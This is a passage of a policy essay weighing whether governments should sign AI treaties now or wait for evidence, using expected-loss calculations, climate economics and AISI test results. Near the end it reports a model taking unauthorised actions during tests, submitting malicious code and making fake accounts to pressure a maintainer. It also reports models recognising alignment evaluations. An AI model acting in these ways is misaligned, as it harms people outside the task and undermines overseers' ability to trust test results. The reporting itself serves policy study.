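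These lags are short compared with the time treaties take. In October 2026, two years after the Council of Europe's convention opened for signature, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but only one of the five ratifications the convention needs to take effect, the EU's. If governments started negotiating only after a closed model showed a dangerous ability, an open model would probably have the same ability long before any treaty applied.

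Release does not end all control, though, because anyone who downloads a large model still needs powerful computers to run it. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A government could still regulate the data centres that serve such models to millions of people, even if it couldn't reach every private copy.

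Falling compute needs weaken that remaining control. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. Prices have also fallen. In AISI's tests, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek cost about $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude. Prices also include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to compute needs.

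The compute needed for training matters more for a treaty that caps training runs. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a cap at 10²⁵ would no longer block it. The parties could not reverse the advances in methods. They could lower the cap, but it would then apply to many more companies and universities.

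Failing to register chips is easier to recover from. Inspectors must later find or ignore every chip sold before a register exists. If the world's stock doubled every year, a register that started two years late would begin with four times as many unrecorded chips. But as new chips were registered, the same growth would cut the unrecorded share to half after another year. Delay would therefore lead only to several years of poor coverage, unless the unrecorded chips were enough to do the harm that the treaty was meant to prevent.

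Dependence builds more gradually. An army that plans its operations around AI may stop training people in the older methods, and a hospital may no longer employ the staff who once did the work. Either could go back, but retraining would take years, and the defence ministry or the hospital's patients would have good reasons to object.

The Digital Omnibus shows how postponement can contribute to this process. If a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before the duties apply, the company can keep it there and sell new units of the same model without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Each month of delay therefore lets companies add products that the later rule won't fully cover.

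AI that speeds up AI research would shorten every deadline on the list. If a year's progress took three months, a two-year negotiation would span eight years of progress at the old pace. Open models that stayed three months behind the leading ones would lag by what used to be a year's progress, which would give more protection against their misuse. But governments would find it harder to keep up with the leading companies. They could order those companies to stop, though the company or state in front would have the most to lose from agreeing, and stopping would not undo its discoveries.

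The list should include two kinds of catastrophe. A disaster that kills many people is irreversible for them, but the survivors can still write rules and may be more willing to. Human extinction, or a lasting loss of human control over AI, would leave nobody able to make the later decision or use what governments had learned by waiting. There are no past cases of this second kind from which to estimate how likely it is.

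### Hard and soft irreversibility

An entry is *hard* if no amount of money or effort can undo it, as with deaths and released model weights. It is *soft* if someone could undo it, even if that meant political embarrassment, a long negotiation or paying to refit a factory. Most entries fall between the two, and both lists contain hard ones. For example, a cap that delayed a life-saving medicine by two years would cause deaths that no amendment could reverse.

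If every loss that is hard to undo counted as a veto, a government could neither sign nor wait. It would also give weight to permanent events that hardly matter, because a loss can be permanent and still be small. Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 and can never recall them. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* scores that model at 39.9 on a scale where the best result of its era is 100, and today almost any free model is better.

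A loss that can be undone can still be larger than a permanent one. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a bad rule that costs 10 a year and takes 11 years to amend costs about 83 in today's money, while a permanent loss of 1 a year costs 20.

Treating soft losses as permanent distorts the choice in a different way, by making every treaty seem too risky to sign and every delay too risky to accept. But a soft loss can become permanent if the correction takes too long. An amendment that takes 11 years, for example, is useless against a danger that arrives in two. The list therefore has to show how long each entry would take to reverse and estimate when the reversal would be needed.

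### Rules that cause foreclosure

A rule can also prevent a better one from being adopted later. If governments licensed only a handful of companies to train advanced models, those companies would gain the money, expertise and political access to resist any later rule that threatened their position. A ban on open weights could have a similar effect by leaving the best models with a few owners. It would also stop some safety research, which, as AISI notes, requires access to a model's weights.

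Treaties can lock in such advantages. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and any amendment needs the consent of all such states that belong to the treaty. Many governments judge that bargain worthwhile because it has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that reserved frontier models for two countries might be worthwhile too, but its drafters should list the concentration of power as a drawback of binding.

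The table gives the main entries. Where the evidence is an argument rather than a recorded case, the time is a rough judgement.

| Choice | What becomes hard to undo | Time to reverse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind | EU duty that does not yet apply | About 8 months | Digital Omnibus |
| Bind | Treaty text that two-thirds of parties must agree to change | 11 years in one case, over 17 in another | Nuclear material convention; London Protocol |
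| Bind | Treaty text that all parties must agree to change | No upper limit | Council of Europe convention |
| Bind | Standards built into hardware | Years | Argument |
| Bind | Control concentrated in a few firms or states | Decades | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Wait | Released weights | Never | AISI; Raschka on how soon they arrive |
| Wait | Lower compute needs | Never | Epoch AI |
| Wait | Unregistered chips | Several years | Argument, assuming fast growth |
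| Wait | Military and economic dependence | Years | Argument; EU exemption for existing systems |
| Wait | Faster AI research | Pace: uncertain; discoveries: never | Argument |
| Either | Deaths, or a catastrophe that ends later choice | Never | Certain if it happens; likelihood disputed |

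## Calculate whether to bind or wait

Once a government has its two lists, it has to weigh the chance of being stuck with a bad rule against the chance of losing a good one. Nobody has measured the numbers below, and they only illustrate how the parts of the decision fit together.

### The calculation

Suppose governments choose today and can choose again at a second date some years from now. AI is either dangerous without the rule or safe without it. Four probabilities matter:

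- p = 0.2 is the chance that AI is dangerous without the rule.
- q = 0.5 is the chance that decisive evidence arrives before the second date, whichever way it points.
- r = 0.8 is the chance that governments cannot withdraw a mistaken rule.
- f = 0.6 is the chance that governments can no longer impose a needed rule.

A needless rule causes a loss of 4 before the second date and 20 after it, while a missing rule causes losses of 5 and 100. The units are arbitrary, and the figures already include any discount for delay. They count only losses from mistakes and exclude the burdens of a rule that the world needs because those burdens are worth bearing.

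Binding is a mistake only if AI is safe, which has a probability of 1 − p = 0.8. The needless rule then causes an immediate loss of 4. Governments avoid a later loss of 20 only if evidence arrives and they can withdraw the rule, and the chance of both is q(1 − r) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. They therefore lose the 20 with probability 0.9, an expected loss of 18.

Loss from binding = (1 − p)[4 + 20(1 − q(1 − r))] = 0.8 × (4 + 18) = 17.6

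Waiting is a mistake only if AI is dangerous, which has a probability of 0.2. In that case, the lack of a rule causes an immediate loss of 5. Governments avoid a later loss of 100 only if evidence arrives and they can still impose the rule, which has a probability of q(1 − f) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. They therefore suffer the later loss with probability 0.8, so it averages 80.

Loss from waiting = p[5 + 100(1 − q(1 − f))] = 0.2 × (5 + 80) = 17.0

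Waiting is better, but only by 0.6, and small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. With the other numbers fixed, the loss is 19.2 − 3.2q from binding and 21 − 8q from waiting, so waiting is better only when q exceeds 0.375. If f is 0.9 instead of 0.6, the loss from waiting rises to 20.0 and governments should bind.

The formula favors binding in one respect because it leaves out the chance that a rule signed now will fail. If every rule had a one-in-ten chance of failing to prevent the harm, the loss from binding would rise by 2.1 and the loss from waiting by only 0.4, because a government that waits often ends up with no rule.

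### If no evidence arrives

The formula also assumes that governments change course only on evidence. If none arrives, those that signed stay bound and those that waited stay unbound, which may not be their best choice. At the second date, a government that waited and still puts the probability of danger at 0.2 would expect to lose 0.8 × 20 = 16 by binding and 0.2 × 100 = 20 by staying out, so it should try to bind.

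Suppose governments would try to impose a rule even without evidence, and that the attempt fails with the same probability of 0.6. If AI is dangerous, the loss from waiting is 5 + 60 = 65 with or without evidence, which adds 0.2 × 65 = 13 to the expected loss. If AI is safe, governments that see no evidence may impose a needless rule, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. The expected loss from waiting falls from 17.0 to 16.2, and waiting is then the better choice whenever q is above about 0.06.

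The evidence-only assumption seems closer to how governments behave. A government that refused to sign for lack of evidence would find it awkward to sign later without more evidence. But the gap between 0.375 and 0.06 is large, so anyone who recommends waiting should say what governments ought to do if the evidence never comes.

### When evidence favours binding

In the valley example, the prospect of a survey could help only the planner who held back. Here, the prospect of new evidence helps whether governments bind or wait, because they can sometimes correct either mistake. Under the evidence-only assumption, raising q from 0 to 0.5 reduces the loss from waiting by 4.0 and the loss from binding by 1.6.

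Better evidence therefore favours waiting only while 100p(1 − f) is greater than 20(1 − p)(1 − r). With these numbers, the left side is 8 and the right side is 3.2. If f rises above 0.84, a better chance of evidence becomes a reason to bind, because governments that wait can then rarely act on what they learn, while governments that bound can still sometimes withdraw.

### Opposed irreversibilities in climate economics

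Economists ran into the same problem with climate change in the 1990s. A power company that fits equipment to cut its emissions can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. If it waits, the gases it emits stay in the atmosphere for a long time. Pindyck (1998) argues in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that a climate policy therefore has both sunk costs and "sunk benefits", which are the permanent damage it prevents. Ignoring the sunk costs overstates the case for acting now, and ignoring the sunk benefits understates it.

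Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, put both irreversibilities into a two-period model in which governments learn about the damage between the periods. The prospect of learning is a reason to emit less today, in case the damage is severe, and a reason to invest less in pollution control, in case it is slight. Kolstad could not say in general which reason is stronger. According to Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, the answer depends partly on how quickly the gases decay and the equipment wears out.

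Kolstad treated environmental irreversibility as a limit on later choices, because society can stop emitting but can't emit less than nothing. That limit matters only if society would later want negative emissions. In Kolstad's companion simulations it never did, so only the sunk cost of equipment had any effect, and the simulations favoured weaker controls. Foreclosure, the loss of the power to impose a rule, likewise matters only if some government would have wanted to use that power.

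Ulph and Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming fails Epstein's conditions, which therefore can't settle whether the prospect of learning calls for lower emissions. The model fails them because today's emissions do harm later as well as narrowing later choices. The Ulphs derived another condition that is sufficient for the irreversibility effect, but a model can fail that too. Their theoretical result is that learning does not always favour cuts, a more limited claim than the one Times Higher Education reported, that cutting emissions would be economically damaging and raising them might even help.

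Gollier and colleagues separated the effect of accumulation from the effect of irreversibility. In their model, past use of a possibly harmful good adds to later damage. Even if people could undo the accumulation, the prospect of learning more would change how much they should use today. That prospect makes them better off on average, which encourages use, but it also makes their future more variable, which encourages caution. Which effect is stronger depends on their attitude to risk, through the condition on prudence given earlier. Irreversibility adds a separate reason for caution.

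In their simulations with relative risk aversion of 0.5, moving from no information to a signal that makes one of two outcomes 70 percent likely lowered the best level of use today from 10 to 4 without irreversibility, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With risk aversion of 1, information made no difference until irreversibility began to limit later choices, and then it favoured caution. With risk aversion of 2, the two effects worked against each other, and more information lowered use over one range and raised it over another.

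Whether the net effect favors acting early or waiting depends on the sizes of opposing effects, which economists have tried to estimate. In *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, Fisher and Narain (2003) found that sunk equipment costs reduce the best early investment in cutting emissions. Long-lasting gases increase it, and so does a risk of damage that grows with the stock of gas. In their numerical model, sunk costs had a stronger effect than either of the other two factors.

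Pindyck's model also gives a reason to delay. In its simplest version, the harm done by each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random, and a government can pay a sunk cost to end emissions. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a threshold of harm at which the government should act. Pindyck's formula multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no upward trend in the harm and a yearly volatility of 20 percent, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm reaches twice the ordinary threshold. At a volatility of 10 percent, the multiple is about 1.4.

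Pommeret and Prieur point out that environmental irreversibility creates no option value in Pindyck's model, so only the sunk cost of policy raises the threshold. When they give both irreversibilities an option value, they find that society can pollute more today than it would without irreversibility if cutting emissions later is cheap, because it can count on the later policy. If the later policy is expensive, society should pollute less. In the version they fitted to climate data, the best level of pollution is lower than it would be without irreversibilities. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, also disagree that more uncertainty means more delay. In their model, small uncertainty has no simple effect, but large uncertainty about the environment justifies cutting emissions immediately.

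The climate literature therefore doesn't create a presumption for or against early AI rules. Fisher and Narain's result depends on the sunk cost of abatement equipment, and nobody knows whether complying with an AI treaty would involve similar costs. A cap on training runs might need little new equipment, while a rule requiring counters in every chip would need a lot.

### Two arguments from real options

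Both sides of the AI debate have borrowed the theory of real options. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) uses it to argue against passing AI bills. A regulator can act now or hold its authority in reserve until it knows more, so lawmakers should have to justify the flexibility a new law uses up. When technology outpaces the law, Rinehart argues, waiting is often the best response.

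Rinehart counts the danger of getting a rule wrong early but gives much less weight to the danger that the reserved authority will stop being useful. If the authority always remains useful, f = 0 in the calculation and the loss from waiting falls from 17.0 to 11.0, well below the 17.6 from binding. Rinehart's conclusion follows if that assumption holds.

In a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) treat regulation itself as the investment. A government that regulates also acquires options to delay, expand, revise or abandon the rule as evidence arrives. Because AI might cause "near-existential" harm, they recommend erring on the side of caution while monitoring the rule and being willing to reopen it.

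This argument counts irreversible harm from waiting and assumes governments can manage lock-in by staying flexible. If they could always withdraw a mistaken rule, r would be 0 and the loss from binding would fall to 11.2, well below the 17.0 from waiting. The two arguments use the same theory but lead to different advice, largely because they rest on different assumptions about which choice a government can reverse.

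| Assumption | Loss from binding | Loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers (r = 0.8, f = 0.6) | 17.6 | 17.0 | Wait |
| A later rule is usually impossible (f = 0.9) | 17.6 | 20.0 | Bind |
| A later rule is always possible (f = 0) | 17.6 | 11.0 | Wait |
| A mistaken rule can always be withdrawn (r = 0) | 11.2 | 17.0 | Bind |
| Both choices fully reversible (r = 0, f = 0) | 11.2 | 11.0 | Wait |
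| Both choices fully irreversible (r = 1, f = 1) | 19.2 | 21.0 | Bind |

Rinehart is writing about bills, mostly in American states. f is probably lower for a domestic law than for a treaty, because Congress can regulate American companies whenever it has the votes. But r is probably lower too, since a legislature can amend its own laws, as the EU did with the Digital Omnibus. When both choices are fully reversible, the losses are almost equal. Option value then gives little reason to prefer either, and the argument has to be about how likely the harm is and what the rule would cost.

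Rinehart also counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that already apply to AI, and regulators can use consumer protection and product recall powers too. If such tools halved the later harm from a missing rule, waiting would lose only 9.0. But these are American powers, and they would do little about a model trained abroad or weights that people have already downloaded.

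Rinehart holds that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". Better detection raises q, and when f is 0.6, each 0.1 increase in q reduces the loss from waiting by 0.8. When f is 1, raising q does not reduce the loss, because governments would detect a danger they could no longer stop.

The Harvard paper's weak point is its list of options. A treaty party can rarely revise a rule alone, so an AI treaty has the options Gibson and Tang describe only if its drafters write them into the text.

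Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which also argues for holding back on AI rules because information has option value, wants future rules to include expiry dates and mandatory reviews. These clauses lower r, and with the other numbers unchanged, binding becomes the better choice once r is below 0.725. Climate research offers some support for temporary rules. According to Pindyck, in another of Kolstad's models, temporary cuts in emissions did better than permanent ones.

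Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, use the language of options to argue for preparing now. They warn that governments that wait to build capacity until the risks and benefits are unmistakable will probably be too late to act proportionately. Bullock (2026) includes liability law and requirements for companies to manage their own risks among the tools that keep options open. In the calculation, preparation lowers f. Each reduction of 0.1 cuts the loss from waiting by 1.0, so a programme that lowered f from 0.6 to 0.4 would be worth 2.0.

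People often frame these disputes as a contest between a precautionary principle, which prioritizes avoiding harm, and an innovation principle, which prioritizes not blocking progress. Kaivanto (2025) argues that the weak forms of the two are compatible, because both require a full account of the losses from wrongly blocking a technology and from wrongly allowing it. An argument that leaves out r or f does not meet that requirement, whichever principle it is based on.

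### Very large losses and disputed probabilities

The calculation is very sensitive to p. With the other numbers fixed, binding is better than waiting once p exceeds 22/107, or about 20.6 percent, and no one can estimate the danger of future AI precisely enough to tell 20 percent from 21 percent.

Experts disagree by far more than that. Suppose one adviser puts p at 2 percent and another at 40 percent. The first expects to lose 21.6 by binding and 1.7 by waiting. The second expects to lose 13.2 by binding and 34.0 by waiting. A minister who uses the average, 21 percent, gets expected losses of 17.4 from binding and 17.9 from waiting. These losses are close because the average combines an estimate that clearly favors waiting with one that clearly favors binding, not because the choice hardly matters.

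Very large losses cause a different problem. Breakeven analysis, one of the methods that Gibson and Tang consider, avoids having to choose a value for p by asking how high it would have to be for the rule to be worthwhile:

| Later cost of a missing rule | Binding is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.27% |

If the later loss includes human extinction, almost any figure for it seems too low, and the required probability shrinks towards zero. An opponent of the rule can argue in the same way that a treaty might help a few governments or companies gain lasting control over everyone else, and that a large enough value for that loss would outweigh the harm from waiting. The result would then depend on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and there is little evidence about either.

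The risk of a permanent catastrophe may justify less early action than the size of the loss suggests. Pindyck describes earlier work by Narain and Fisher in which a catastrophe may arrive at any time and permanently reduce welfare to zero. According to Pindyck, this uncertainty has only a limited effect because it works like a higher discount rate, since people who may not survive give less weight to later benefits. Narain and Fisher nevertheless found in their 2003 paper that investment should rise when it can reduce the risk. Governments need to consider how much a rule would lower the chance of catastrophe, as well as how bad the catastrophe would be.

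### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is a useful check because it doesn't require p. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. The losses in the bind-or-wait calculation are already regrets because the calculation assigns losses only to mistakes.

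| Choice | Regret if AI is dangerous | Regret if AI is safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Wait | 85 | 0 | 85 |

Minimax regret therefore favours binding, while expected loss narrowly favours waiting. These regrets are averages, calculated using q, r and f, over what happens after the first choice. If governments consider only the worst outcomes, where nobody corrects the mistake, the regrets become 24 for binding and 105 for waiting, so minimax regret still favours binding.

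The two methods disagree because minimax regret ignores how likely the danger is. It would recommend binding even if p were one in a million, which is hard to defend when a needless rule does some harm every year. A government that trusts its estimate of p should use that estimate, but one whose advisers' estimates range from 2 to 40 percent has more reason to care about a possible regret of 85.

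Minimax regret also depends heavily on which worst outcomes someone includes. If a needless rule could do more than 90 units of harm after the second date, perhaps by delaying important medicines, the largest regret from binding would exceed 85 and waiting would become the better choice under this method. So even with p left out, the two sides can still disagree about how much harm a mistaken rule could do.

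A partial rule may limit regret better than either binding fully or waiting. If a rule's costs and protection were both proportional to its strength, a rule at about 79 percent of full strength would have a regret of 17.5 whether AI was dangerous or safe. Real rules may not scale this way. A compute cap that covered 79 percent of the world's chips could give almost no protection if a developer could train a dangerous model on the rest.

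## Estimate how fast useful evidence will arrive

In the bind-or-wait calculation, waiting was better only if decisive evidence had more than a 37.5 percent chance of arriving before governments chose again. The calculation used an invented value for that chance, q. A government has to estimate q separately for each uncertainty, because evidence about some dangers arrives within months, while evidence about others may never arrive.

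The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers risk acting too early or too late because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments can reduce some of the delay by paying for tests instead of waiting for evidence to emerge.

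### Four questions about each uncertainty

A government should list its uncertainties and, for each one, write down the observation that would settle it, the likely date of that observation, and whether that date falls before foreclosure. Each uncertainty should be phrased as a question specific enough to test, such as "Can a model break into a hardened company network without human help?", rather than one like "Is AI dangerous?", which no single observation would answer. The government should also decide in advance which answer would lead it to sign, because evidence is useful here only if it can change the decision.

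The uncertainty may be about remedies instead of dangers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a planner who doesn't know how productive safety research will be and must do it with the same computing power used to advance frontier AI. That planner needs to observe how much safer each year of research makes new models.

The table applies the four questions to some of the entries from the lists of irreversible effects. The dates are rough judgements.

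| Uncertainty | Observation that would settle it | Likely date | Before foreclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model break into a hardened network unaided? | A realistic simulated attack | December 2026 | Barely, if open models catch up within a year |
| Does a cap on training compute still block dangerous models? | Yearly measurements of the compute a given ability needs | One to three years | Yes, if the parties can lower the cap |
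| Do models behave the same way outside tests? | Tests that models can't recognise, or good records of real use | Unknown | Unclear |
| Could humans permanently lose control of AI? | Perhaps nothing short of the event | Perhaps never | No |

Evidence has to arrive well before foreclosure, because governments need time to act on it. Suppose an open-weight model with a dangerous ability is three years away, and a treaty would take two years to negotiate and bring into force. Only evidence that arrives in the first year would be useful. If evidence arrives at a steady rate, with an even chance of appearing within the three years, then q, the chance that it arrives in time, is about 21 percent. With the other numbers in the bind-or-wait calculation unchanged, waiting would lose 19.3 and binding 18.5, so governments should bind. If they had a draft text ready and needed only one year to conclude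 the treaty, q would be 37 percent and the two losses would be almost equal.

### Passive and active learning

The irreversibility effect assumes passive learning, which comes with time alone. *Active learning* requires someone to produce information, for example by testing models, collecting incident reports or releasing a product in stages. *Learning by doing* is active learning that comes only from developing or deploying the technology further, and it carries the technology's own risks.

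A government that merely waits learns only passively. Economists have built several models of how to regulate AI while learning about its harms. These models have conflicting implications for speed and rest on different assumptions about how the learning happens.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to its capability, and some can't switch back.

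Society begins with a probability μ that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at an average rate of λ per year, so every year without a disaster makes society a little more optimistic:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The number of sectors using the technology doesn't appear in this equation, so society learns equally fast whether every sector adopts the technology or none does. Early adoption therefore exposes more sectors to damage without speeding up learning. The best policy is to start slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

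In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive, and half the sectors that adopt the new technology can't switch back. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years, and the formula implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18. If it improves by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should take longer when the new technology improves faster because the possible damage grows with its capability, while a short delay gives up little of its long-run benefit. This result holds only if damages are large, and when they are small, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

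Learning at this rate would barely help a government deciding about a treaty. After three years without a disaster, μ would fall only from 20 percent to about 18 percent, and it would take 20 years to reach 8 percent. The rates are illustrative, but they show how little a government can learn about a rare event from a few years without one.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by noting that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. They accept that early adoption might teach society more, but leave that case to later work.

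### Gans: learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) examines that case in a two-period model. If AI is harmful, the chance that a planner finds out during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so the planner learns nothing with no adoption and learns the truth with full adoption.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The planner thinks harm is 30 percent likely and counts the second period at 0.9 of the first. Adopting AI everywhere for one period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2) but reveals whether AI is harmful. If it isn't, which has a probability of 0.7, the planner keeps using it and gains 1 in the second period. The expected value of that gain today is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which brings the total to 0.43. A planner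 who waited would gain nothing and learn nothing about the harm, so the planner should adopt at once.

Here the planner can abandon AI after bad news. If adoption is permanent, the prospect of learning slows some planners and hurries others. With the same benefit and damage, a planner who thinks harm is 20 percent likely would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but should now adopt only about 69 percent, to limit the damage if bad news comes. A planner who thinks it is 26 percent likely would otherwise adopt nothing, but should now adopt about 47 percent in order to find out. (These figures come from Gans's payoffs. Two of the formulas in the January 2024 version contain algebraic slips and would give different numbers.)

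Gans also uses Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption in the same model and calls it "lab learning". If adoption is reversible, lab learning gives no reason to change the amount of adoption today. If adoption is permanent, it leads an optimistic planner to delay but does not change a pessimistic planner's choice. Changing only the source of the information is therefore enough to change the advice.

Gans argues that laboratory tests work best when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as they often do for medicines and building materials. These tests can miss harms that depend on how large numbers of people respond, such as the effects of a new social media algorithm. Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms, including job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that society could not survive or reverse.

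Gans's practical advice is more cautious than the reversible model, in which the planner adopts either everything or nothing. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accepts that some consequences of AI will probably be hard to reverse, and recommends small experiments that could expose harms while there is still time to limit them.

### Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles: learning from a limited release

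How much a small experiment can teach is the central assumption in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer can first release an AI system to a limited number of users, n. The chance of learning something useful about its harms is

π(n) = (n/κ)^α, for n below κ

where κ is the number of users needed to be sure of learning, and α is less than 1. If κ is a million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10 percent chance of producing information, and a trial with 250,000 has a 50 percent chance. The first users teach the most for the harm they may cause. As long as starting a trial has no fixed cost, some testing is therefore worthwhile whenever full release looks too risky but might turn out to be safe.

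An unregulated developer releases its system to too many people because it ignores most of the harm to others and, by assumption, is more optimistic than the rest of society. A tax on expected harm would correct this only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, and developers would have reason to feign pessimism to reduce the tax. Under the best policy in the model, the regulator first either allows release or requires a limited trial. After a trial, it either approves the system or withdraws it. An earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) instead recommended combining mandatory tests with liability for harm.

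Companies sometimes run such trials without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model while it gathered information about the risks.

The trial is valuable because the regulator can end it. Guerreiro and colleagues represent irreversible release by not counting the second period, which makes a trial's information worthless. Nobody can recall an AI system's weights once they are published, so their model supports testing the system before publication but not publishing the weights as an experiment.

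| Model | Where information comes from | Is release reversible? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | The passage of time | Only in some sectors | Start slowly |
| Gans, reversible adoption | Use throughout the economy | Yes | Adopt quickly unless harm is too likely |
| Gans, permanent adoption | Use throughout the economy | No | Optimists slow down; some pessimists begin |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited group of users | Yes | Test, then approve or withdraw |

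A government can use different models for different questions about AI. Researchers can study hacking skill in a laboratory, while the effects of AI tutors on schoolchildren may become clear only after years of use. For some dangers, evidence comes with both time and use, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) combines the two in a single model. All of these models are mainly about how widely society uses AI, whereas many proposed treaties would limit training. A company can train an AI system and test it privately, which produces evidence without exposing the public to it through ordinary use, although someone might still steal the system or it might act outside the test.

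### What a testing programme is worth

Suppose governments in the bind-or-wait example could fund a testing programme that raised q from 0.5 to 0.8:

Loss from binding = 19.2 − 3.2 × 0.8 = 16.6

Loss from waiting = 21 − 8 × 0.8 = 14.6

Waiting was already the better choice, with a loss of 17.0, so the programme lowers the smallest achievable loss by 2.4 and is worth up to that much to governments. If they had already bound themselves, it would be worth only about 1.0, because they could seldom use good news to withdraw a needless rule.

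If evidence arrives at a steady rate, raising q that much would require it to come about 2.3 times as fast as before. The programme would also lose its value if it took so long that f, the chance that governments can no longer impose a needed rule, rose from 0.6 to 0.75. Waiting would then again lose 17.0, and binding would be slightly better.

Tewari (2026) finds a similar condition in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* for a company unsure whether to adopt AI. A pilot is better than waiting only if its lessons carry over to full-scale use and are worth more than the pilot costs. By the same reasoning, tests on small models are worth little to a treaty negotiator unless they help predict what larger models will do.

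Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to reveal. During cybersecurity tests that AISI (2026) ran in July, models took unauthorised actions against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm, and AISI has since worked on stronger containment and monitoring. But any assessment of a testing programme has to include the chance of a worse accident.

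### Fast learning about hacking

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of governments learning quickly by testing. AISI builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into step by step. As of April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, AISI reported. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

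AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A government that had asked in April whether AI could compromise a hardened network unaided had its answer within eight months, which is less time than it usually takes to negotiate a treaty.

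The test measured what the models could do under favourable conditions. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. An attacker using the public versions against an alert security team would find it harder. The test did not measure how much harder, which matters to a government trying to estimate real damage.

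Models are also outgrowing the tests. Experts spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*), and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Once a model succeeds every time, the range can't measure how much more that model can do, or whether the next one is better.

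AISI's forecasts had the same problem. AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises a year's expected growth from a little under threefold to almost sixfold, and newer models have since exceeded the faster projection. A government that used the November estimate to predict when its options would be foreclosed would have greatly overestimated how much time it had.

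### Tests that models recognise

Tests are less informative about how a model will choose to behave, because the model may recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 percent of cases.

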